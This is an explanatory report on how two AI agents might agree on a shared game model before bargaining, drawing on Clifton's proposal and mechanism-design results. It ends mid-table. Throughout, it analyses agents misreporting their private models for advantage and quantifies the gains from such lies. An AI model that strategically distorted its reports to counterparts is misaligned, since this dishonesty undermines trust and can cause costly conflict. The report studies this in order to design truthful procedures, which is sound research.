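# How AI agents can agree on a common game model without either gaining by misreporting

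## Why two agents may need one game model, and how they could agree on it

Collaborative game specification is a proposed family of procedures for two AI agents that must bargain with each other but understand their situation differently. The agents first agree on one explicit description of the situation, then use it to work out a deal. *Collaborative game specification* (Clifton, 2021) introduced the idea under this name as a working paper for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a London research group that studies conflict between powerful AI systems. An agent can exploit such a procedure by describing the situation in its own favour to get a better deal. Economists have long studied how to remove the incentive for such lies, in bargaining theory and in mechanism design (the study of rules that give self-interested parties a reason to be truthful), mostly with people, firms and states in mind.

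The proposal belongs to a wider field, cooperative AI, which studies how machines and people can find arrangements that benefit all of them. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a self-driving car that wants to cross several lanes of busy traffic. Another self-driving car is willing to make room, but only if the first commits to moving along and not settling in its lane. Both would gain from a deal, but their interests differ, and such mixed motives create problems of trust, deception and commitment. In *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (2023), Conitzer and Oesterheld give an example with much larger stakes, the "flash crash" of 2010, when the Dow Jones index dropped by about 9 per cent and high-frequency trading algorithms played a major part. They argue that game theory supplies the basic language for such interactions.

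### Games, equilibria and private information

In game theory, a game is any situation in which each party's result depends on the others' actions as well as its own. *A Survey on Hypergame Theory* (Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis, 2025) breaks a game down into players, actions, payoffs and information. A payoff is a number for how much a player values an outcome. A *game model* is an explicit description of the players, their available actions, the outcome of each combination of actions, and each player's payoff for that outcome. For two players with two actions each, the whole model fits in a small table.

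Chicken is the standard game for two agents who each want their way but both do worst if neither yields. Each can insist or yield. In the version below, the first number in each cell is agent 1's payoff and the second is agent 2's.

| | Agent 2 yields | Agent 2 insists |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 yields** | 2, 2 | 1, 3 |
| **Agent 1 insists** | 3, 1 | −10, −10 |

A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices from which no player can gain by changing its own choice alone. Agent 1 does better to insist if agent 2 yields (a payoff of 3 rather than 2) and to yield if agent 2 insists (1 rather than −10). The same holds with the roles swapped, so both outcomes in which exactly one agent insists are equilibria. Mutual yielding is not an equilibrium, because either agent could gain by insisting. In a third equilibrium, each agent insists with probability 1/12.

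When a game has several equilibria, an agent that has decided to play its part in one still does not know which one its counterpart has in mind. If they prefer different equilibria and each plays its part in the one it prefers, their choices conflict. Game theorists call this the equilibrium selection problem. The problem also makes it hard to judge what a game is worth to its players. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) gives the example of someone who must decide whether Alice and Bob play Chicken or receive five dollars each. The better choice depends on which equilibrium, if any, that person expects Alice and Bob to play.

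Another difficulty is private information, which is whatever one player knows and the other does not, such as its own payoffs or whether it has committed itself to carrying out a threat. Each player then needs beliefs about what the other knows, about what the other believes about it, and so on without end. The usual way to stop this regress is to assume a *common prior*, a single probability distribution over the unknowns that all players start from and that each updates on its private information. In the corresponding equilibrium, called a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, each player's plan is its best one for every piece of private information it might have, given the other player's plan and the common prior.

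That assumption is doubtful for AI agents trained by separate designers, even if it serves economists well. (A *designer* here is the person or organisation that builds and deploys an agent; the term in the literature is "principal".) Clifton (2020) calls this difficulty the prior selection problem in *Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment*. An agent's "belief" may be a complicated property of a neural network, many priors may be reasonable, and nothing ensures that two designers will arrive at the same one.

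### How differing models lead to conflict

In Clifton's example, one agent, the threatener, demands resources from another, the target, and threatens some dire harm if the target refuses. The target cannot tell whether the threatener is committed to carrying out the threat or is bluffing. With numbers chosen here for convenience, the target loses 3 if it gives in, 10 if it refuses and the threat is real, and nothing if it refuses and the threat is a bluff. If it thinks the threat is real with probability *p*, it loses 10*p* on average by refusing, so it gives in only if *p* is above 0.3.

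The threatener does not want to carry out the threat either, since that is the worst result for both. It commits itself only if it expects the target to give in. Suppose it thinks the target's probability is 0.5 when it is actually 0.2. It then expects the target to give in, so it commits itself and makes the threat. The target compares an expected loss of 2 with a certain loss of 3 and refuses, and the threatener carries out the threat because it is committed. Both agents reasoned correctly from the numbers they had.

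The harm would not have happened if both agents had used the same value of *p*. If *p* is above 0.3, the target gives in. If it is 0.3 or below, the threatener expects a refusal and does not commit itself to the threat.

Both agents still care a great deal which value they share, though, because the target loses 3 if the value is high and nothing if it is low. Suppose they agree to report their figures and use the average. Honest reports of 0.5 and 0.2 give 0.35, and the target has to give in. If the target reports 0.05 instead, the average is 0.275 and the threatener leaves it alone. Clifton notes this incentive to understate, and the threatener has the opposite incentive. Agreeing to pool beliefs therefore removes one source of conflict but creates a reason to lie, which is the harder problem.

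Clifton lists several options for the designers. They could build a single agent together, which removes the bargaining. They could coordinate on the complete design of both agents. Or they could agree only on a procedure by which their agents choose an equilibrium and a common prior in high-stakes encounters. For the prior, he suggests that designers might fix in advance a measure of how well a probability fits the data both agents have seen, and have the agents adopt the best-fitting value. He adds that differing priors are a special case, since agents may model their interaction as entirely different games. Collaborative game specification, which he published the following year, addresses the general case.

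Agents that watch each other for a long time may still not converge on the truth. Clifton gives an example in *Weak identifiability and its consequences in strategic settings*, using the ultimatum game. In this game, a proposer offers a responder a share of a pot, and if the responder refuses, neither gets anything. A responder that turns down shares below 0.2 may dislike unfair splits in themselves, or it may be building a reputation that will bring better offers later. In Clifton's model, its refusals depend only on the sum of the strength of its dislike and its expected future gain. A responder with 0.15 for dislike and 0.05 for future gain therefore behaves exactly like one with 0.05 for dislike and 0.15 for future gain, and an observer can't tell them apart however long it watches.

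The difference shows when both sides know they will meet only once, so reputation no longer matters. The first responder now accepts anything above 0.15 and the second anything above 0.05. A proposer that started 90 per cent sure of the reputation story is still 90 per cent sure after a million observations. It expects about 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855 from an offer just over 0.05 and about 0.85 from an offer just over 0.15. It therefore makes the low offer, and if the responder is of the first kind, both get nothing. A proposer that started from even odds would have made the higher offer and reached a deal. Clifton acknowledges that the example is tilted towards failure (0.9 is only just high enough to favour the low offer), but even without that tilt, two agents can share every observation and still hold different models of the same counterpart.

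The study of players who perceive different games goes back to Bennett's 1977 work on "hypergames". Trencsenyi and colleagues define a hypergame as a set of perceptual games, one for each player, which records the participants, actions and preferences as that player sees them. In their example, two agents play rock-paper-scissors and one of them does not realise that scissors is an available move. The unexpected outcomes that can follow are called "strategic surprise", and one classic application of the theory is to the fall of France. The theory also has higher levels, at which one player holds a view of the other player's perceptual game, and the threatener's mistake about the target's *p* is an error at that level. But hypergame theory began as a tool for analysing conflicts after the event. It provides a way to describe a mismatch, whereas Clifton wants the agents to remove it before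 they act.

### Agreements that presuppose a shared model

A second reason to want a common model is that some promising methods for limiting conflict appear to need one before they can start. Clifton has in mind both agreement on how to solve a game and a newer family of methods, safe Pareto improvements. A safe Pareto improvement changes how agents bargain so that all of them are better off, whatever their original strategies were. One example, from DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, is the surrogate goal. An agent gives its successor a new goal that the successor cares about slightly more than the old one, so that other agents threaten the new goal instead, while the successor concedes no more than before.

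Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, build such improvements from an explicit payoff table. In one of their examples, the base game is Chicken with slightly different payoffs, an extra action for one player, and the ability to make payments. The players agree to play a symbolic "token" game and let its result determine what they actually do. Each original payoff *v* becomes 0.5*v* + 2.5. Each player's payoff from a collision rises from −9 to −2, a payoff of 1 becomes 3, a payoff of 3 becomes 4, and the top payoff of 5 stays the same, so no entry gets worse for either player. Because the new table is a rescaled copy of the old one, the players have reason to play it as they would have played the original, and they don't need to agree on how they would have played the original.

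This works only if both players start from the same payoff table. To turn the collision payoff of −9 into −2, they commit to a lottery between a collision and mutual yielding (worth 3 to each), with a 5/12 chance of collision. Suppose one player instead has a model in which a collision is worth −1 to it. For that player, the lottery is worth about 1.33, while the rescaling calls for 2. The token game is then no longer a rescaled copy of the game that player believes it is in, so the reason for expecting the same play no longer holds.

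Clifton says only that such techniques *seem* to require a common, explicit model, and that caution was justified, because a shared model is only one way to avoid conflict. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024), players act through computer programs that can read each other's code and renegotiate. Players who do what is best by their own beliefs are then guaranteed a minimum payoff, without having to coordinate on a particular improvement. DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (June 2026) models bargaining without assuming that players have accurate beliefs about each other's commitments or coordinate on a Nash equilibrium.

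Agreeing on a game model does not remove every cause of conflict. DiGiovanni describes two AI systems that can each bind a successor to demand 60 per cent of some resource, where each learns of the other's commitment only after a delay. Both may commit to these incompatible demands before either finds out, even if they agree perfectly about the payoffs.

### The procedure step by step

Each agent has a private model of the game. The model may be explicit, in which case the agent already plans with it, or implicit in a trained network, in which case someone has to extract it with interpretability tools. Without a common model, each agent would follow its *default policy*, which acts on its private model. In Clifton's proposal, the agents first try to agree on a common model.

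1. Each agent sends the other a *report*, the game model that it claims to hold. The report may contain a *distortion*, a difference between what the agent reports and what it believes. In the simplest version the reports are *cheap talk*, messages that cost nothing to send and that the other side cannot check.
2. Each agent decides whether to accept the other's report. It refuses if the two reports lie too far apart, since a large gap is evidence of a lie.
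3. If both accept, they apply a *merging rule* that turns the two reports into one *merged game*. Clifton's toy example averages the two payoff tables.
4. They apply a *solution rule* to the merged game and carry out the result. In the toy example they play the Nash equilibrium with the largest total payoff, a choice that Clifton makes for illustration only.
5. If either agent refuses, both fall back on their default policies.

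The designers do most of their work before the agents meet. Clifton assumes that the agents have limited computing power and can apply only fairly simple policies to the model they have estimated, but their designers can simulate many encounters. The designers take the training method they would have used anyway and widen the set of policies it searches to include policies that report a model, include a list of acceptable merging rules and solution rules, and specify when to refuse. Training then shows which of these policies do well. The models may be far more complex than a four-cell table. Clifton mentions partially observable stochastic games, which describe how some part of the world changes over time as several agents act on incomplete views of it. Where the payoffs themselves are uncertain, the agents would have to agree on a common prior as part of the merged game.

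He sees two ways this could reduce the risk of conflict. First, some approaches to AI development train a system to imitate a demonstrator. Such a system would need many demonstrations of good bargaining, which people could provide by going through the procedure. Second, it could help humans who bargain with each other and have powerful AI tools. He sees a practical obstacle to the first use, because the demonstrators would have to write down game models that may be extremely complex, and do so strategically. He suggests starting with a model extracted from a trained policy and trying out different ways of reporting in a good simulator.

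The paper also calls for "unexploitable" methods for agreeing on a model but does not define the word. Clifton concedes that the selection problems recur when designers choose policies for their agents, because that choice is itself a game with many equilibria. His formal treatment gives the designers a common prior by assuming that both train their agents on the same distribution of environments and that the agents later meet that distribution in use. He calls this extremely unrealistic. He leaves open how much the procedure helps when designers do not coordinate.

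### Chicken with noisy readings

A small example, made for this text and modelled on the "noisy Chicken" in Clifton's paper, measures how much two agents lose by acting on separate models. Clifton also simulated his game with deliberately distorted reports. The payoffs here are those of the Chicken table above. The two coordinated outcomes, in which exactly one agent insists, each have a total payoff of 4, but the agents do not know that the totals are equal. Each agent observes the difference between the totals with an error drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. By default, each agent plays its part in whichever coordinated outcome it observes to have the larger total.

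Each reading favours either outcome with probability one half, which leaves four equally likely cases.

| Agent 1's reading favours | Agent 2's reading favours | What happens | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 insisting | Agent 1 insisting | Agent 1 insists, agent 2 yields | 3, 1 |
| Agent 2 insisting | Agent 2 insisting | Agent 1 yields, agent 2 insists | 1, 3 |
| Agent 2 insisting | Agent 1 insisting | Both yield | 2, 2 |
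| Agent 1 insisting | Agent 2 insisting | Both insist | −10, −10 |

The agents clash a quarter of the time, and each averages (3 + 1 + 2 − 10)/4 = −1 per encounter. If they always acted on the same reading, each would get 3 half the time and 1 the other half, for an average of 2, which is 3 more per encounter.

If the true totals are equal, better instruments would not help, because only the sign of each reading matters. The agents would still clash a quarter of the time with errors a hundred times smaller. Accuracy helps when the true totals differ. If they differ by one standard deviation of the error, the chance of a clash falls to about 13 per cent, and if they differ by two, it falls to about 2 per cent. The agents therefore need a common model most when the two ways of settling the matter are about equally good.

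The figure of −1 is also partly a result of the crude default policies. Two agents that ignored their readings and each insisted with probability 1/12 would average about 1.92. Clifton justifies crude policies by assuming limited computing power, and the procedure's benefit should be smaller if that assumption is wrong.

Here too, the agents may misreport. An agent receives 3 if the merged game favours the outcome in which it insists and 1 if it favours the other, so each can gain up to 2 by skewing its report. But if they skew their reports so far apart that one agent refuses, both return to their default policies and receive an average of −1.

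## Deciding what the procedure must guarantee

Each agent in the Chicken example can gain by skewing its report, so the designers have to decide how much protection against skewed reports they want before they choose a merging rule. Clifton comes closest to defining "unexploitable" in his paper's appendix, where he says designers should look for a pair of policies that forms a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, does better than any equilibrium among the default policies, and ends in a common model with high probability. This aim doesn't require the agents to be honest. Economists have stricter standards, and theorems about when a procedure can meet them.

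### Six possible guarantees

Agent 1 has private model *a*, and agent 2 has private model *b*. When agent 1 reports *x* and agent 2 reports *y*, agent 1's payoff is *U*(*x*, *y*; *a*, *b*). The payoff depends on both private models because each agent may know something about the game that the other has missed. Agent 1 is honest if it reports *a*.

| Guarantee | Meaning | Formula for agent 1 |
|---|---|---|
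| Dominant-strategy | Honesty is best whatever the other agent reports | *U*(*a*, *y*; *a*, *b*) ≥ *U*(*x*, *y*; *a*, *b*) |
| Ex post | Honesty is best whatever the other agent's model is, as long as the other agent is honest | *U*(*a*, *b*; *a*, *b*) ≥ *U*(*x*, *b*; *a*, *b*) |
| Bayesian | Honesty is best on average, as long as the other agent is honest | E[*U*(*a*, *b*; *a*, *b*)] ≥ E[*U*(*x*, *b*; *a*, *b*)] |
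| Bounded gain | No lie to an honest agent gains more than a stated amount ε | *U*(*x*, *b*; *a*, *b*) ≤ *U*(*a*, *b*; *a*, *b*) + ε |
| Designers' equilibrium | Agents may lie, but neither designer would gain by switching to another reporting policy | *V*(*s*, *t*) ≥ *V*(*s*′, *t*) |
| Participation | An honest agent expects to do no worse than under the default policies | E[*U*(*a*, *b*; *a*, *b*)] ≥ E[*D*(*a*, *b*)] |

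E stands for agent 1's average over the models agent 2 might hold, given *a*. *V*(*s*, *t*) is agent 1's average payoff when the designers give the agents reporting policies *s* and *t*, and *D*(*a*, *b*) is agent 1's payoff when both agents follow their default policies. In the designers' equilibrium, *s* and *t* are the chosen policies and *s*′ is any alternative to *s*. The other formulas must hold for all models and reports, and matching formulas must hold for agent 2.

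A dominant-strategy guarantee implies an ex post one, which in turn implies a Bayesian one. *The limits of ex post implementation without transfers* (Feng, Niemeyer and Wu, 2023) gives an example that helps distinguish the two strictest guarantees. Two agents must jointly choose either a safe option, worth 0 to both, or a risky one. Each privately observes a number between −1 and 1. The risky option is worth, to each agent, their own number plus β times the other's. If β is 0, neither agent's payoff depends on what the other knows, and the ex post and dominant-strategy guarantees coincide.

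If β is 1, the risky option is worth the same to both agents. Suppose they take it whenever their reported numbers add up to more than 0. This rule has the ex post guarantee, because both want the same decision and so neither gains by lying to an honest partner. It lacks the dominant-strategy guarantee, because lying can help when the partner misreports. Suppose the numbers are 0.3 and −0.1, so that the risky option is worth 0.2, but agent 2 wrongly reports −0.5. If agent 1 reports honestly, they take the safe option, whereas if it reports 0.6, they take the risky one.

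The Bayesian guarantee is weaker because it depends on what the agents believe about each other. Under a different rule for Chicken, agent 1 insists if both reported readings favour the same outcome, and agent 2 insists if they don't. If agent 1 expects agent 2's reading to go either way with equal probability, it will insist half the time whatever it reports, so it has no reason to lie. But if it learns that agent 2's readings favour one particular outcome 60 per cent of the time, it can report that outcome in every encounter and insist in 60 per cent of them. Jehiel, Meyer‐ter‐Vehn and colleagues (2006), in *The Limits of ex post Implementation*, give this sensitivity to beliefs as the reason for wanting a more robust guarantee. The problem is worse for agents without a common prior.

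The participation guarantee depends on when an agent decides whether to take part. The formula in the table applies when the agent knows its own model but has not yet heard from the other agent. A weaker version requires only that the agent do no worse on average over all its deployments. An agent that can still walk away after seeing the proposed deal needs a stronger guarantee, since the deal may reveal something about the other side. All three versions assume that an offer to take part does not itself change how the counterpart behaves if the procedure fails, a condition called participation independence.

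### A one-sided lie in Chicken

In the Chicken example with noisy readings, suppose the agents average their reports and always accept the merged game. Agent 2 is honest. Agent 1 distorts its report in its own favour by one noise unit (one standard deviation of the error). Agent 1 gets its preferred outcome if the two errors add up to more than −1. Their sum has a standard deviation of √2, so the probability is Φ(1/√2), about 76 per cent, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Agent 1's average payoff is then 0.76 × 3 + 0.24 × 1 = 2.52, and agent 2's is 1.48.

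| Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 1 gets its preferred outcome | Average payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Honest | 50% | 2, 2 |
| Distorts by one unit | Honest | 76% | 2.52, 1.48 |
| Honest | Distorts by one unit | 24% | 1.48, 2.52 |
| Distorts by one unit | Distorts by one unit | 50% | 2, 2 |
| Default policy | Default policy | – | −1, −1 |

Designers can gain by lying under averaging, so it gives no dominant-strategy, ex post or Bayesian guarantee. The average gain is 0.52, but a bounded-gain guarantee has to hold for every pair of readings, so its bound must be at least 2, the gain from a lie that flips the outcome. Larger distortions succeed even more often, 92 per cent of the time at two units and 98 per cent at three, so unless something limits them, each designer will want to distort more than the other.

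A designers' equilibrium does exist if distortions can't exceed one unit. Each designer then does best by distorting by the full unit, whatever the other does. The two distortions cancel, and each agent gets 2 again. Clifton's simulation had a similar limit. His designers could choose a distortion of 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1 noise unit, and he found a single equilibrium.

Whether a liar has exploited an honest agent depends on the default payoff used for comparison. An honest agent that meets a liar gets 0.52 less than it would in an honest exchange. This is still far better than a default of −1, and because the agents never clash, its payoff can't fall below 1 however large the lie. But two agents who each insist with probability 1/12 get 1.92, and with that as the default, a distortion of only 0.15 noise units is enough to leave the honest agent worse off for having joined.

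### What the revelation principle permits

Designers mostly can't avoid the stricter guarantees by letting agents lie in some harmless equilibrium, because of the revelation principle. *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) states that for any equilibrium of any bargaining game, there is a procedure with the same outcomes in which the players simply report what they know and honesty is an equilibrium.

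That procedure adds a coordinator to the original game. Each player privately tells the coordinator what it knows. The coordinator works out what each player would have done in the original equilibrium, given the information that player reported, and carries out those actions. If a player could gain by lying to the coordinator, it could also have gained in the original game by acting as if it had different information, so the original strategies would not have been an equilibrium.

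A pricing game that Chatterjee and Samuelson analysed illustrates the principle. A seller and a buyer each name a price at the same time. If the buyer's price is higher, they trade at the average of the two, and otherwise they don't trade. The object's value to each is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. In equilibrium, the seller asks for two thirds of its value plus 1/4, and the buyer offers two thirds of its value plus 1/12. A seller with value 0.3 therefore asks for 0.45 and a buyer with value 0.6 offers about 0.48, so they trade at about 0.47, though neither has stated its true value. In the equivalent honest procedure, both state their true values. They trade if the buyer's value is at least 1/4 higher than the seller's, and the price is one third of the sum of the two values, plus 1/6. For values of 0.3 and 0.6, the price is again about 0.47.

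The revelation principle shortens proofs of impossibility. If no procedure under which agents report honestly can achieve some result in a Bayesian equilibrium, no other procedure can either. But the principle doesn't ensure that agents will report honestly under a given procedure, and it rests on conditions that two AI agents may not meet.

One condition is a coordinator who keeps reports confidential and sticks to the rule after receiving them. Horner, Morelli and Squintani, who study third parties in disputes, observe that optimal mechanisms quite generally require this kind of commitment. Agents that send their reports directly to each other have no coordinator unless their designers supply one.

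A procedure with an honest equilibrium may also have equilibria in which agents misreport. In the safe-or-risky example with β equal to 1, suppose agent 2 always reports −1. No report by agent 1 can raise the sum above 0, so agent 1 loses nothing by always reporting −1 too. Both agents then always take the safe option, even when they would both prefer the risky one. Full implementation is the stronger aim of removing all such equilibria. Yan (2024), in *Information About Other Agents in Mechanism Design*, finds that extra information about the other agents can eliminate unwanted equilibria, so a designer may want agents to receive noisy signals about each other.

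The proof also assumes that an agent with one private model can do anything an agent with a different model could. This assumption fails when something limits how agents can lie, as in the Chicken game with distortions of at most one unit. In the equivalent honest procedure, the coordinator would add the distortions itself. An agent could then claim a reading three units higher than its real one, a lie that the limit ruled out in the original game. A designers' equilibrium among restricted policies can therefore achieve outcomes that no honest procedure can, but only while the restriction holds.

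### Private payoffs and lost deals

The best-known limit comes from Myerson and Satterthwaite, who consider a seller with one object and one buyer. Each knows what the object is worth to itself and treats the other's value as a random draw independent of its own. Both are risk neutral and can pay money. If the two ranges of possible values overlap and every value in them can occur, no procedure can combine honesty in the Bayesian sense, the participation guarantee for every possible value, and a trade whenever the object is worth more to the buyer than to the seller, unless it receives an outside subsidy.

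The reason is that the gains needed to make both sides report honestly add up to more than trade creates. Suppose again that both values are uniform between 0 and 1. A buyer with value 0.61 can copy the report of a buyer with value 0.60 and gain 0.01 more than that buyer whenever the trade goes through. Reporting honestly must give it at least as much, so a buyer's expected gain must rise with its value at a rate equal to its chance of trading. If every worthwhile trade takes place, a buyer with value *v* trades with probability *v*, so it must expect a gain of at least *v*²/2, which averages 1/6 over all buyers. By the same reasoning, sellers must also gain at least 1/6 on average. Buyers and sellers together therefore need at least 1/3, but trade creates only 1/6 on average. A subsidy would have to cover the other 1/6, which is as much as the entire gain from trade.

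Without a subsidy, the best possible procedure allows trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4. Average gains are then 9/64, or about 84 per cent of the possible 1/6. Seven out of every 16 worthwhile trades do not happen, but they are the ones that would gain the parties least. The pricing game reaches this optimum even though both players misstate their values.

The theorem depends on values varying continuously. Myerson and Satterthwaite give a counterexample in which the object is worth either 1 or 4 to the seller and either 0 or 3 to the buyer, with equal probability. A fixed price of 2 then produces every worthwhile trade, and neither side has a reason to lie. If values in between have even a small probability, the counterexample fails. Adding goods has mixed effects. *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading* (Figueroa, 2026) studies two agents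 and two assets. When each agent owns one of two different assets, the gains from trade cover the cost of getting both agents to take part only if the assets are complements, meaning that they are worth more together than separately.

These assumptions only partly fit two agents reporting game models. They fit best when an agent reports something that matters only to itself, such as how much it values an outcome. They fit badly when both agents estimate the same facts, because what one has seen is then relevant to the other's payoff, and their estimates will be correlated. The trading problem also differs from Chicken in that not trading is sometimes the right outcome, whereas a collision never is. The theorem gives reason to expect some lost deals when agents' own payoffs are private, but the figure of 84 per cent applies only to the uniform example.

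### When each agent's information matters to both

The results on ex post guarantees are more restrictive, and more relevant to agents that estimate the same game. Jehiel and colleagues assume that each agent's private information consists of several numbers and affects both agents' payoffs, and that agents can make payments. They show that for generic payoff functions, meaning all but exceptional ones, the only deterministic rules with the ex post guarantee are those that choose the same outcome whatever the agents report.

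To see why, suppose a rule switches from one outcome to another along some boundary in the space of possible reports. For honesty to be best, each agent must be indifferent between the two outcomes along that boundary, once payments are included. The agents must therefore have the same rates of substitution between pieces of information, meaning how much one number must rise to make up for a fall in another. Two arbitrary payoff functions will almost never have matching rates.

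A game model fits this description well. Even the four-cell table for Chicken has eight payoffs, and each agent's estimates may help the other to judge its own. Most ways around the problem need something this setting lacks. Bikhchandani (2006), in *Ex post implementation in environments with private goods*, constructs a sale that meets the ex post guarantee when buyers hold several pieces of information. It works because a buyer doesn't care whether the object goes to its rival or stays unsold, whereas almost any change of outcome in a two-sided bargain affects both agents. Even in the sale, the seller has to keep the object when the two highest values are close. Hashimoto (2008), in *Generic Impossibility of Partial Ex Post Implementation with General Utility Functions*, drops the assumption that payoffs rise in step with money and still finds that rules that induce honest reporting must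 be almost constant.

Agents that only exchange messages can't use payments, and Feng and colleagues show that this lack of payments makes the problem worse. Their theorem also covers agents that have a single number each. In the safe-or-risky example with β equal to 1/2, an agent's own number counts twice as much as the other's. If the numbers are 0.4 and −0.3, the risky option is worth 0.25 to agent 1 and −0.1 to agent 2, so they disagree. If agent 1's number were 0.8, the option would be worth 0.65 to agent 1 and 0.1 to agent 2, and both would want it.

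A natural rule takes the risky option only when both agents want it. If agent 1 has 0.4, it can then claim 0.8 to get the risky option. Agent 1 wants that option in both cases, so the rule can remove the incentive to misreport only by making the same choice in both, even though the agents disagree at 0.4 and agree at 0.8. The same reasoning applies to other pairs of cases, and together they force the rule to make one choice in every case. The argument works for any β strictly between 0 and 1, however close the agents are to having identical interests or to not needing each other's information.

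In general, the theorem requires continuous information and at least a little disagreement and dependence on the other agent's information. It also covers random rules when there are two alternatives, but may not cover all of them when there are three or more. Two AI agents that estimate a shared game, want different things from it and can exchange only words fit these conditions more closely than those of any of the other theorems.

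The theorem isn't needed for Chicken. Agent 1 prefers to insist regardless of what either agent has observed, so its report can't be allowed to affect the chance that it insists. The same is true of agent 2, so a rule with the ex post guarantee must ignore both reports. The agents could toss a public coin and average 2 each, the same as they get from honest merging here, because both outcomes have the same total. Merging is better only when the totals differ, since a coin picks the smaller one half of the time. Tossing a coin also requires the agents to agree beforehand on which two outcomes to toss for.

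Designers could settle for a slightly weaker guarantee. *Posterior Implementation versus Ex-Post Implementation* (Jehiel, Meyer-Ter-Vehn and colleagues, 2007) considers rules under which an agent's behaviour is best given the information the procedure reveals, but not necessarily given everything the other agent knows. It shows by example that this guarantee can be met where the ex post one can't. The weaker guarantee would suit agents that see only the final decision better than agents that read each other's full reports. Payments that depend on later outcomes may also avoid some of these limits.

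### When conflict is always wasteful

In the trading problem, walking away could be the right result, but in war there is a settlement that both sides would prefer to fighting. Fey and Ramsay (2009), in *Mechanism design goes to war*, ask whether any procedure can then reduce the chance of conflict to zero. Two countries dispute something worth 1. If they fight, each expects to get its probability of winning minus its cost of fighting. Either can start a war after seeing the proposed settlement and drawing conclusions from it, so their participation guarantee is the most demanding of the three versions.

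If the countries' costs of war are independent and are the only private information, the countries can keep the peace simply by dividing the prize according to their known chances of winning, and neither has to report anything. Private information about strength makes peace harder to guarantee, because one country's strength affects the other's chances. Suppose the prize is worth 1, each country at its strongest would give itself a 70 per cent chance of victory, and war costs each of them 0.15. Each then needs at least 0.55 to accept a settlement, and the total of 1.10 is more than the prize. If war cost each of them 0.2, they would need 0.5 each and could split the prize equally.

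Reports can't help, because if a procedure never leads to war, a country receives only its settlement. It will make whichever report brings the largest settlement on average, so honesty requires that every report bring the same average settlement. Strong and weak countries must then expect equal settlements, large enough for the strongest to accept. Fey and Ramsay prove that peace is possible only if the total cost of war is at least the chance of victory that the strongest version of country 1 expects, minus the chance that the strongest version of country 2 gives country 1. In the example that is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. An outside party could make up any shortfall with a subsidy (0.1 when war costs each country 0.15), but destroying part of the prize to punish strong claims doesn't help.

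The answer can change if countries decide earlier whether to participate. In another of their models, the two war payoffs are private and always add up to less than 1, with all such pairs equally likely. No peaceful procedure exists if countries can reject a settlement after seeing it. If they must decide beforehand, a powerful third party can give each country what it claims its war payoff is, and take 1 away from each whenever the two claims add up to 1 or more. A country whose true payoff is 0.4 but which claims 0.6 gets 0.6 two thirds of the time and −0.4 otherwise. That averages about 0.27, less than the 0.4 it would get by being honest. Fey and Ramsay, in *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining*, similarly conclude that doubt about the other side's costs is fairly harmless, while doubt about its strength makes peace much harder to guarantee.

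The model resembles Clifton's procedure in three important ways: an agent sees the other's report before it decides, either agent can force both back to their defaults, and both have information about the same underlying contest. The fit is weaker in that Fey and Ramsay assume a common prior and reduce the dispute to the division of one prize. In Chicken with the crude default policies, peace would be easy to secure anyway, since the defaults are worth −1 to each agent and a deal is worth 4 in total. Peace is harder to secure when agents have good defaults and privately know how good they are.

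van Damme and Lang (2024), in *Two-Person Bargaining when the Disagreement Point is Private Information*, analyse that situation. Their players know what every agreement is worth to both sides but not what the other would get if talks failed, which is its disagreement payoff. In their example, two players must give an indivisible dollar to one of them, and each gets 25 cents if they can't agree. They may settle on a lottery. If each player's attitude to risk is private, and each surely prefers an even lottery to disagreement, then the even lottery is the only symmetric rule that never wastes anything. Under complete information, standard theories of bargaining would give the more cautious player a higher chance of winning the dollar.

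Their general result applies when the best agreements lie on a straight line, so that one player's gain is a proportional loss to the other, and when every combination of disagreement payoffs is possible. An honest rule that always reaches an efficient agreement must then give each player the same expected payoff whatever its disagreement payoff is, even if the two players' disagreement payoffs are correlated. The result can fail if the line is curved or there are three or more players. Chicken is a straight-line case because mutual yielding, at (2, 2), lies halfway between the coordinated outcomes, (3, 1) and (1, 3). If the agents have private defaults, a procedure that always ends in one of these deals can't reward the agent with the better default. If each default could be worth as much as 2.2, no fixed division of the total of 4 would satisfy both participation guarantees.

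Van Damme and Lang's result fits this problem poorly because their players already agree on the payoffs of every agreement. Those payoffs are much of what two agents with different game models would be trying to settle, so the result describes a dispute that could remain after they had successfully merged their models.

### Accepting a small gain from lying

These theorems don't exclude a rule under which lies gain only a little. In Chicken, the agents could use the merged game with probability *w* and otherwise toss a fair public coin to decide who insists. A lie that flips the merged game then gains at most 2*w*, and the distortion of one noise unit gains 0.52*w* on average. An honest agent's average payoff is at least 2 − *w*, however much the other agent lies.

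How large *w* can be depends on the default. If the default is worth −1, the agents can use the merged game every time, and an honest agent still does better by joining. If the default is worth 1.92, *w* can't exceed 1/12 without leaving an honest agent that meets a determined liar worse off than under the default. The agents would then use the merged game in at most one encounter in twelve and lose most of the benefit of finding the larger total.

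van Damme and Lang object to a related compromise, in which the players accept a small chance of disagreement. Players who can see that an outcome is wasteful will want to renegotiate it, and if they expect to do so they may not accept the rule in the first place. The coin toss avoids this problem as long as the agents can't pay each other, because neither coordinated outcome in Chicken can be improved for one agent without hurting the other. Once they can pay, an agent that would gain more from the outcome with the larger total could offer to buy it, and they would be bargaining again over the figures they had tried to merge.

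## Writing each agent's view down as a game

All the guarantees above concern reports, and the reports in the examples were easy to write, being either a single reading or a four-cell table. A trained agent usually has no such table to copy. Someone has to choose a format and fill it in from whatever is available, such as a learned model of the world, a description in words or a record of the agent's behaviour. Each of these sources produces honest mistakes, and a liar can pass off a deliberate distortion as an honest mistake.

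### Choosing a format

| Format | What it contains | What it can leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff table | Each player's payoff for each combination of actions | The order of moves, and what each player sees before acting |
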